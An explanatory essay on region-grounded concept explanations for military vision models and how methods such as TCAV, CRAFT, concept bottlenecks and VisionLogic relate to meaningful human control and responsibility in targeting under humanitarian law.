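# Concept-level explanations and meaningful human control over targeting systems

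## Targeting, human control and the place of the vision model

Armed forces use computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to help find targets. Such a model can label a vehicle in drone footage as a tank or a truck in a fraction of a second, but it normally gives no reason for the label. Some newer methods produce region-grounded concept explanations, which list the visible features that led to a classification, such as tracks or a gun barrel, and mark where each one appears in the image. "Meaningful human control", a term from arms diplomacy, is the demand that people, not machines, effectively decide on each use of force and answer for it. Concept explanations are relevant to this demand because a person who has to approve an attack on an object that software picked out may want to know why the software picked it.

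### From image to attack

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into each other. Following a single object makes it easier to see where a vision model fits.

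Suppose a drone is filming a road. A person or software first has to find an object, such as a dark rectangle under trees. The next step is to identify it as, say, a lorry or a missile launcher. A commander then decides whether to attack. Much of what matters to that decision may not be visible in the images, such as who lives in the house next door or what the attack would gain. If the commander decides to attack, a crew or a machine engages the target. Analysts then check new images to see what the weapon hit.

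The vision model is used mainly in finding and identifying, and less in assessing. It receives a grid of numbers from a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar, but not the commander's intent or intelligence reports unless the designers supply them separately. For each object it detects, it returns a box (four numbers that define a rectangle in the image), a label and a score. The complete output for the vehicle under the trees might be a rectangle, the words "missile launcher" and the number 0.87.

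The model's label and score provide little information, and it is easy to read too much into them. The label comes from a list that the developers fixed before training, so an object of a kind they left out gets the wrong label or none. The score often isn't a true probability, though it looks like one. A score of 0.87 means that 87 in 100 such detections are right only if someone has checked the scores against known outcomes, on images like those now coming in. The system also displays nothing that scores below a threshold, which an engineer may have chosen months before the commander sees the screen. A low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one hides real objects, which may include a person standing beside the target if the same model detects people.

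The best-known system of this kind is Project Maven, which the US military set up in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after its introduction, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Maven may not have caused the rise, but the finding doesn't support the common argument that better recognition spares civilians, even though supporting evidence should have appeared there.

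### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The same box, label and score can go to a person or straight to a weapon. In a decision-support system, they go to a person, who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a person activates the weapon, which then applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Such weapons do not require AI. Mines fit the description, and so do the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against missiles.

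Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian vehicle will strike it unless something prevents the attack. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. An explanation could help them do this because it can be shown with the label, before they decide.

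The timing is much less favourable with an autonomous weapon, because the user makes the decision at activation, before knowing which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The software could produce an explanation only after classifying that object, when there may be nobody in a position to read it. Engineers could still use explanations in testing, and investigators could use them after an attack. According to the ICRC, though, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time and who might have a few seconds to read an explanation.

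A single machine can be both kinds of system. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. Haste can also blur the boundary between the two kinds. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 feared that people would be unable to keep up with checking what AI targeting software produces. An explanation helps operators only if they have time to read it.

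### What the attacker has to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, places three main rules on anyone who attacks.

- **Distinction:** an attacker may target only military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** an attacker must not launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
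- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

The ICRC applies these rules to all military uses of AI, including decision support. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. The user of an autonomous weapon can make this legal assessment only before activation, so it must cover every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

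The label "missile launcher" helps in applying the rule of distinction but contributes little to assessing proportionality, which requires estimating civilian harm and judging what the attack would achieve.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence considered a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a human supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and could be entirely legal if the controlling system applied the legal principles properly. At the time, British ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

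Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons, thought these positions were inconsistent. In *Killer Robots* (2013), it argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so the ministers' promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing unless it is made more specific. It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it said has three requirements at a minimum. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and "why any specific object has been suggested as a target".

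So meaningful human control has included a demand for reasons from the beginning. Article 36 did not specify how detailed those reasons should be or how to check that they were the real ones. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) added only that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining it and records that many states welcomed it at a meeting in Geneva in May 2014. It appealed partly because diplomats with no technical training could use it to discuss a shared aim without first predicting how robotics would develop. Its vagueness probably helped too. Some people took it to require a human decision on every target, while others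 thought careful design and reliable performance could be enough control. UNIDIR did not think this vagueness made the term unusable, since the law of war already relies on terms that its treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering".

People used the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether it meant control of the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. It was also unclear whether the demand applied equally to gathering intelligence, identifying the target, weighing civilian harm and deciding to strike. A vision model affects some of those steps far more than others. The United States disliked the word "control" and wrote of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its 2012 directive. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), American criticism has continued while the term has gained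 support at the United Nations. The 2026 negotiating text in Geneva uses "control and human judgement".

### The responsibility gap, tracking and tracing

Philosophers had meanwhile been worrying about who is to blame when, for example, an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians. The programmer may not have intended it or been there, and the commander may have followed procedure and had no way to foresee it. Punishing the machine would be pointless. They call it a responsibility gap when a serious wrong has been done and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

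Naming an officer who will be liable whatever happens does not close the responsibility gap, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming an officer who lacked them would be unfair, and a court would find it hard to convict. The officer needs actual control, so someone has to work out what control consists of when a machine stands between the person and the effect.

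Their answer adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the machine, which gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The condition they call *tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, under which the system must register children at the target if there are any, and must not if there are none. One correct answer is not enough, because the answer has to change when the facts change. Their example is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs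 in which most of the wolves stood on snow. It did well on similar photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was responding to the background. Its score on similar photographs could not have revealed this, but an explanation that marked the snow might have.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Control fails if the programmers know the system's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts the responsibility without understanding the limits.

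Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, and is plainly guilty. The conditions also do not require anyone to be operating the weapon. Some writers insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control at a distance, though they doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough to exercise it. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) goes further and argues that a weapon with no human in the loop can be an extension of its user's will, and therefore under meaningful human control by its nature. Explanations matter mostly to the people who test and approve a system if control can be complete at activation, but they have to reach an operator in time if control requires judgement about each target.

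Under the 2018 account, designers also have a duty that bears directly on explanations. Users are obliged to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

### From philosophy to engineering

The two conditions don't tell an engineer what to build, so later work has tried to make them more practical by deriving four properties from them. First, the system should have an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical limits, and stay inside it. Second, the people and the software should have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. Third, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability to control it. Fourth, each action of the system should be explicitly linked to decisions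 by people who knew that they were responsible. An explanation could plausibly help with the second property by showing an operator that the model is relying on something irrelevant, but it cannot give the operator more time or authority.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) drew a framework of five core elements, including awareness, from official statements and scholarship published since 2013. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, found it striking that this framework concentrates on the operator and leaves out the many other people who influence a weapon. His own framework maps the whole chain, from the user and any remote supervisor to designers, trainers, regulators and society at large. Such a map suits tracing well, because one can ask at each link who knows enough and is able to act.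 Tracking is harder, as Calvert acknowledges, because whether a system responds to human reasons depends on details of its technical design that his framework does not cover. Concept explanations are supposed to reveal those details.

In philosophy, tracing means connecting an outcome to a person who understood the system and can answer for it. *Traceability*, a common term in military policy, is the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and how it reached a given output. Either can exist without the other. Investigators might be able to replay a whole episode from a log of the image, box, label, score and model version, even if nobody had understood what the model tended to confuse. An officer may thoroughly understand a simple automatic gun, and answer for it, though it keeps no log. "Tracking" also has a second meaning, which is the military one of following a moving target.

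The question is whether an explanation that names visible features and locates them in an image can help people judge an attack beforehand and reconstruct the decision afterwards.

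## How a region-grounded concept explanation is produced

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer's outputs are called its activations. The chain can be split after a given layer into a first part, g, which turns an image x into activations z = g(x), and a second part, h, which turns those activations into a score hₖ(z) for each class k. An engineer can read every activation, but a single image may have thousands of them, and none is labeled. To explain a classification in terms of tracks or a gun barrel, software has to link patterns in z to words, and then link those words to places in the image.

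A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, does not use words. For each pixel, it gives the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. The resulting heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not what about them was influential. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". A heatmap did not explain the mistake. The paper's own method traced it to two patterns, which Fel and colleagues interpreted as "dirt", which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and "ski pants", which people typically wear to clear snow. A bright heatmap patch over the back of a lorry would be just as ambiguous, since the canvas, its colour and a shadow can all occupy the same pixels.

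### Directions in activation space

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that most later work builds on. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The network turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*. Moving the activations z a little way along v makes them more like those of striped things.

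The next step is to measure what this does to the class score. For one image, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(z + εv) − hₖ(z)] / ε = ∇hₖ(z) · v

A positive S(x) means that a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") summarises this over a whole class:

TCAV = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

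If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1.0. Even a random set of pictures will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

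This explanation is post hoc, meaning it is computed for a model that was not designed to produce explanations, and it requires no retraining. A tester could use it to check a suspicion, such as whether snow affects the class "wolf". But the analyst has to think of the concept first, and the score describes a class without showing where the concept appears in an image. The vector also picks up whatever the example pictures have in common. When the researchers trained one on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort striped images, pinstripes ranked highest. A vector for "gun barrel" might similarly reflect the open sky behind the barrels.

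### Finding concepts without labels

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts without anyone having to guess them first. ACE takes about 50 images of a class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, from 15 large pieces to 80 small ones. It passes every segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, discards those that fit poorly and calculates a TCAV score for each group. For police vans, the important groups included the tyres and the police logo, but not the asphalt. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked.

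People found the groups coherent. Thirty participants picked out the odd segment from a set of six 99% of the time, slightly more often than with hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less when asked to describe a group in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. This matters if a word such as "barrel" will appear on an operator's screen, because a tester has to pick the word. In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted the four most important concepts of a class at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still gave the right label more than 80% of the time.

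CRAFT, the method that produced the "ski pants", replaces grouping with a factorisation. It begins with images that the network assigned to a class, including wrongly assigned ones, because correct cases alone could hide the network's biases. It takes random crops of these images and stacks their activations into a matrix A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise

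½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

so that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, a direction in activation space much like v above. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Because nothing is negative, the method describes every crop as a sum of parts, which people find easier to interpret than parts that cancel out.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept in U by a random factor between 0 and 1, which weakens or removes the concept, then rebuilds the activations and runs them through h. If Y is the resulting output and Mᵢ the random factor applied to concept i, the concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

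Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

CRAFT scores each concept by the share of the variation in the output that involves it, alone or in combination with other concepts. It then works backwards from each concept's coefficient to the pixels and draws a separate heatmap for each concept, which makes it a region-grounded method. For the class "chain saw", it found the engine and the blade, but also a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Nobody had to label the concepts in advance, but someone still had to look at the image crops to identify a concept as "jeans".

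### Building the concepts in

A *concept bottleneck model* avoids the search by making the network predict named concepts first. In the version by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the prediction is

y = f(g(x))

where g turns the image into a short list of concept values c, such as "bone spur: 0.9", and f calculates the answer from that list alone. Developers can train g and f separately, train g first and then fit f to its outputs, or train both together by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ allows the concepts to drift from their labels if that improves the answer.

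In grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). But in identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network, and separate training raised the error to 24.0%.

The model is attractive mainly because a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a blemish on the X-ray, she can set its value to zero and f will recalculate the grade. In simulations, correcting some of the concepts improved accuracy substantially. Later designs try to make these corrections more dependable by limiting how much unrelated information the concept values can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes this extra information, and the models' accuracy rose with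 every group of concepts corrected. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts started much lower and gained little from the first few corrections.

All of this requires labels for every concept in every training image, and shortcuts in the labelling can undermine the result. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy, so they used a majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". If most army lorries in a dataset were camouflaged, the same rule would label them all as camouflaged, including those painted plain green, and "camouflage" would mean little more than "army". Newer versions save labour by taking concepts and their labels from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that represents pictures and text in a shared space.

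### Marking the region

An ordinary bottleneck model lists concepts without locating them. In a convolutional network, the traditional design for image recognition, location is fairly easy to recover because the activations keep the layout of the image, so an activation in the top left mostly reflects the top left of the picture. Vision transformers, which have become popular since, cut an image into patches and mix information between them. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that this mixing breaks the link between an activation's position and a position in the image, on which nearly all earlier localising methods relied.

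One way round the problem is to explain the patches themselves. In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) treat the activations of each patch as a draw from one of K bell-shaped distributions, one for each concept, and estimate which concept each patch most likely came from. They also measure stability by altering an image slightly and calculating ‖θ − θ′‖ / ‖θ‖, where θ and θ′ are the concept values before and after the change. An operator watching a moving vehicle would presumably want this number to be small, since an explanation that changed from frame to frame would be hard to use.

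Another way is to bring in a second model to do the locating. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "wheel" and outlines every matching object. As *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) sets out, it computes a value a(p) at each pixel p and converts it into a probability that the pixel belongs to the concept,

P(p) = σ(a(p)), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

along with one overall score for whether the concept is present at all. According to its model card, *SAM 3* does not support complex descriptions and will benefit from further training in niche domains. Infrared images of military vehicles are probably such a domain.

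An accurate outline of a wheel shows that the image contains a wheel, but not whether the classifier used it, because a different model drew the outline. Some designers therefore make the classifier depend on the regions. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), CLIP selects likely concepts for an image, a detector draws boxes around them, and the classifier adds up the evidence from each box, so a user can read the sum as an explanation. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) keeps a bottleneck of named concepts and restricts which parts of the image can inform each one.

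Other work starts from the model's own concepts and checks where they fall in the image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) compared concept activations with hand-drawn outlines of birds. The concept "a blue-gray body" lined up with the indigo bunting in the picture, and unrelated concepts showed almost no overlap. This is a coarse test, because a concept can fall on the right bird but the wrong part. *CFM* (2026) builds automatically named and located concepts into a general-purpose vision model that can also outline objects and write captions. *ConEx* (2026) discovers, locates and scores concepts in an existing classifier without manual selection, but leaves located explanations for vision transformers as an open problem.

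### Testing a region by removing it

Most of these methods rely on a correlation between a pattern in the activations and a recognisable object. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds an experiment and accepts a region only if removing it from the image switches off the internal feature it is supposed to explain.

The method begins at the network's last layer, where the score for class k is a plain sum over features:

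Fₖ(x) = bₖ + Σⱼ Wₖⱼ zⱼ(x)

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, Wₖⱼ is its weight and bₖ is a constant. Each feature's contribution to the predicted class is its weight times its activation. VisionLogic sorts the features by contribution and adds them back one at a time, starting with the largest, until the predicted class has the highest score again. Those features form the explanation. The median number of features per image was one for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and three for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

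VisionLogic then sets a threshold for counting each selected feature as "on". For features with positive activations, this is the lowest activation that the feature had in any correctly classified training image of that class for which it was selected. To find the region, the software makes a heatmap for the feature, draws boxes around the brightest areas, blurs their contents and runs the network again. If the activation falls below the threshold, the software accepts the boxes. If not, it includes dimmer areas and tries again, and after eleven attempts it starts over with a different kind of heatmap. If that also fails, the feature is left without a location. The predicted class does not have to change, so an accepted region is evidence about what kept the feature on. The feature's part in the decision comes from the sum above.

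On 100 images per network, the search found a region for 274 of 276 features in the transformer and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50. The typical accepted region covered 24% of the image for the transformer and 46% for ResNet-50. When Geng and colleagues used randomly placed rectangles of about the same size, these also passed the test for 105 of the 129 ResNet-50 features. Blurring nearly half of an image will often switch a feature off wherever the blur falls, so passing the test is weak evidence that the network relied on that region. The researchers also acknowledge that a blurred patch is itself unusual, and that a feature may react to the blur as well as to the loss of what was there.

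People still have to name the concepts by looking at regions from many images. One ResNet-50 feature responded to fox ears and to church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. The name "fox ear" would be accurate in pictures of foxes, but it would not describe what the feature responds to across all images.

The study also included an experiment with 531 participants recruited online, of whom 465 passed the screening. Each participant did one of three tasks. They looked at examples of a network's classifications, first 5, then 10, then 15. One group saw the examples without explanations, and the others saw them with saliency maps or with explanations from ACE, CRAFT or VisionLogic. After each round, participants predicted the network's answers on seven new images, this time without explanations. The scores below are each group's average accuracy divided by that of the group with no explanations.

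| Task | Saliency map | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (finding a bias) | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver (finding a non-obvious cue) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox (understanding failures) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic beat every alternative in the husky task, including no explanation. In the otter task, it significantly outperformed ACE and CRAFT but not the no-explanation condition (p = 0.16), partly because participants without explanations were already right about 90% of the time. The fox task showed no significant differences. Each group had only 18 to 45 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

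Fel and colleagues reported a score of 1.53 for CRAFT on the husky-or-wolf task, but Geng and colleagues measured 0.89 using the same experimental design. Geng and colleagues adapted the images and showed every method's output as boxes instead of CRAFT's usual heatmaps, and either change might explain the lower score. The scores seem to depend heavily on the images and the display, so VisionLogic's 1.25 may not carry over to other settings either. Neither team found a method that improved on no explanation in the fox task, which was about understanding a model's failures and is probably the closest of the three to what someone checking a target would need. But even that task tested whether people could predict the network's answer, which is a different skill from judging whether the answer is right.

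### The smallest set that keeps or changes the answer

VisionLogic tests one feature at a time, but a classification may depend on a combination, such as canvas and camouflage together, when neither would be enough alone. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation for such cases, given a fixed vocabulary of n concepts.

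- An **abductive explanation** is a set of concepts that is sufficient for the answer. As long as the model keeps these concepts, the class stays the same whichever of the others are erased, and no smaller part of the set has this property.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the class while all the others stay in place. Again, no smaller part of the set would do.

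An abductive explanation gives the reason a model assigned an image to a class, and a contrastive explanation describes what would have changed the class. An image can have many explanations of each kind.

Erasing a concept means editing the activations, not the picture. The researchers get a vector for each concept by feeding captions that mention it into CLIP, and they fit a linear map that translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space and back. Of the three erasure methods they compare, the one they devised themselves computes

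r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

where z now stands for the translated activations and r for the edited version. The columns of C are the concept vectors, G = CᵀC, and G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of G, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix may not have one. The list t contains the desired strength of each concept, which is zero for those to be erased and the existing value for the rest. The formula makes the smallest change to z that meets these targets.

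Checking whether a set of concepts meets the definition of an abductive explanation takes a lot of computation. For a set of m out of n concepts, the software would have to run the model on every combination of the other n − m concepts, or 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ times. With 300 concepts and a set of 10, that is 2²⁹⁰ runs, far more than any computer could complete. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that when the model gives its original answer, restoring an erased concept never changes that answer. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, one run with all the other concepts erased is enough to check the set.

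They tested the assumption by restoring random concepts to sets that had already passed. The sets still passed in 53% to 99% of trials, depending on the model and the class. An abductive explanation found this way is therefore usually sufficient, but for some classes only slightly more than half the time. The contrastive explanations are more reliable because the quick check provably gives exactly the right sets even when monotonicity fails. This is useful for targeting, where someone reviewing a proposed attack may care most about what would have changed the label.

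The experiments covered everyday objects, including cars and trucks, and satellite images of land, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. An image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover all the images in a group, such as trucks that a model had misclassified. Short explanations of one or two concepts applied to more images than long ones. Some of the most widely applicable explanations were bizarre. "Fairy" and "coal" each counted as sufficient for farmland, and one explanation for "ship" combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. The classifier may have relied on something odd, or the translation into CLIP's vocabulary may have attached the wrong word to something sensible, and a user cannot tell which from the method's output. The method also doesn't mark regions, so an operator would need a separate tool to locate the "wreck"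 in the image.

### A worked example

Suppose a bottleneck model uses five concepts to tell army lorries from civilian ones. The numbers here are invented. The model multiplies the strength of each concept (from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 2.0. A total above zero means "army". The last two columns show the results after someone blurs the region marked "canvas cover" and runs the model again.

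| Concept | Strength | Weight | Contribution | Strength after blurring | Contribution after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage pattern | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Canvas cover | 0.8 | 1.5 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Off-road tyres | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.7 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Roof hatch | 0.1 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Company lettering | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
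| **Total** | | | **+1.3** | | **−0.7** |

The function σ turns the first total into a score of 0.79 for "army" and the second into 0.33, so blurring the canvas changes the label to "civilian". Erasing the canvas concept inside the model, however, subtracts only its contribution of 1.2 from 1.3, which leaves 0.1, and the label is still "army". The two tests give different labels because part of the camouflage pattern was printed on the canvas, and the blur removed that too.

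The other methods would explain the same lorry differently. In a model this simple, the derivative along a concept is the concept's weight, so a sensitivity measure like that of Kim and colleagues would rate the roof hatch as highly as the camouflage, although the hatch is barely visible and adds almost nothing to the score. VisionLogic's selection rule would start at −2.0, add 1.8 for the camouflage and 1.2 for the canvas, and stop at +1.0, with those two concepts as the explanation.

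Camouflage and canvas are also an abductive explanation. Of the eight ways to keep or erase the other three concepts, even the least favourable, which keeps the company lettering and erases the tyres and hatch, gives +0.4. The quick check would also wrongly accept the pair of camouflage and tyres. The total is +0.5 with everything else erased, but it falls to −0.1 when the lettering is restored. Monotonicity fails here because the lettering counts against "army", and a vocabulary for telling military from civilian vehicles would naturally include such concepts.

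The shortest contrastive explanation is camouflage alone, since erasing it gives −0.5. An operator who noticed that the "camouflage" was really a tree's shadow could set that concept's strength to zero, and the model would change its label to "civilian".

### What each family provides

The table compares what each method gives the user, what someone has to supply, and which assumptions must hold for the explanation to be right. Whether they hold affects the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output.

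| Family | What it gives | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A heatmap for one image, with no names | One backward pass through the network | A viewer can tell what it was about the bright pixels that mattered |
| Concept activation vectors | A score for how a named concept affects a class, with no location | Example pictures for each concept and repeated training runs | The concept is a single direction, and the examples share nothing else |
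| Discovery without labels (ACE, CRAFT) | Groups of similar image parts, ranked by importance; CRAFT also locates them | Many images of each class and a person to name the groups | Each group corresponds to one thing that people can name |
| Concept bottleneck model | A value for each named concept, which a person can correct | A new model, concept labels for training and sometimes accuracy | The concept values carry only what their names suggest |
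| Grounding with a segmentation or image-text model | An outline or box for each named concept | A second model, probably retrained for military sensors | The classifier used what the second model outlined |
| Removal test (VisionLogic) | A few internal features for each image, with regions that switch them off | Repeated runs for each feature and a person to name it | Blurring removes the evidence without creating new effects, and the region is small enough to be informative |
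| Abductive and contrastive sets | Combinations of concepts that keep or change the answer, with no location | Up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ runs for each abductive check, or one run with the shortcut | Erasure removes only the chosen concept, CLIP's words fit the model and, for abductive sets, monotonicity holds |

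## Three positions on what explanations can contribute

Even if these methods worked perfectly, an operator would learn only which features led a model to label a vehicle "missile launcher". Writers on military AI disagree about how much that would help. Some think the operator cannot be answerable for an attack without this information (the explanation view). Others think she would do better with a thoroughly tested system and long practice in using it (the performance view). Many campaigners for a ban on some autonomous weapons object to letting a machine's classification determine who dies (the dignity view), and learning how the machine classified somebody does not answer their objection. Several writers hold parts of more than one view.

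### The explanation view

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give the most careful argument for the explanation view in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with the epistemic condition on responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter. For example, if someone flips a light switch and a freak fault electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

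Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant called April because accredited software ranked her low. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has no way of knowing this. He knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. Possibly nobody is, since the developers may have tested the software carefully and still been unable to foresee this result.

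In a military version, software labels a vehicle "missile launcher" because of a long cylinder on its back, and an officer approves a strike, but the cylinder is a drainpipe. The officer knows that she is attacking the vehicle, but not that she is attacking a builder's lorry.

1. Somebody should be answerable for each decision to attack.
2. Developers and buyers of the software often cannot be, because many people contributed to it and none of them could have foreseen the particular error. The person who decides on the attack is a better candidate.
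3. That person is answerable only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the descriptions that matter, such as "attacking a civilian lorry".
4. If she relies on an output without knowing what led to it, she is often not in that position.
5. An explanation that gives the considerations behind the output can put her in that position.
6. So people who decide on attacks with the help of such outputs should have such explanations.

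Baum and colleagues defend the fourth premise with a case of disagreement. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons. The software leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the software or overrules it. If the software's recommendation matches his own, he does what he would have done anyway. They conclude that unexplained advice is either pointless or destroys the responsibility that the human was there to bear.

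The claim that agreement is pointless seems too strong. An analyst who is 70% sure that a vehicle is a launcher has reason to be surer if a reliable model agrees, provided that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. The point about disagreement is more convincing. Baum and colleagues accept that following whichever of the two has the better track record sometimes works. But the records may be equally good, or nobody may know how good they are because nobody finds out which decisions were right. This is probably often the case in targeting, since a strike can destroy the evidence of what was there.

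Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He argues that explanations let people justify what they do in morally important situations, that being able to justify an action helps make them responsible for it, and that this responsibility brings meaningful human control. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, raises the same worry in terms of military doctrine, under which commanders are expected to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. A commander who cannot explain an AI system's conclusion may be unable to do that.

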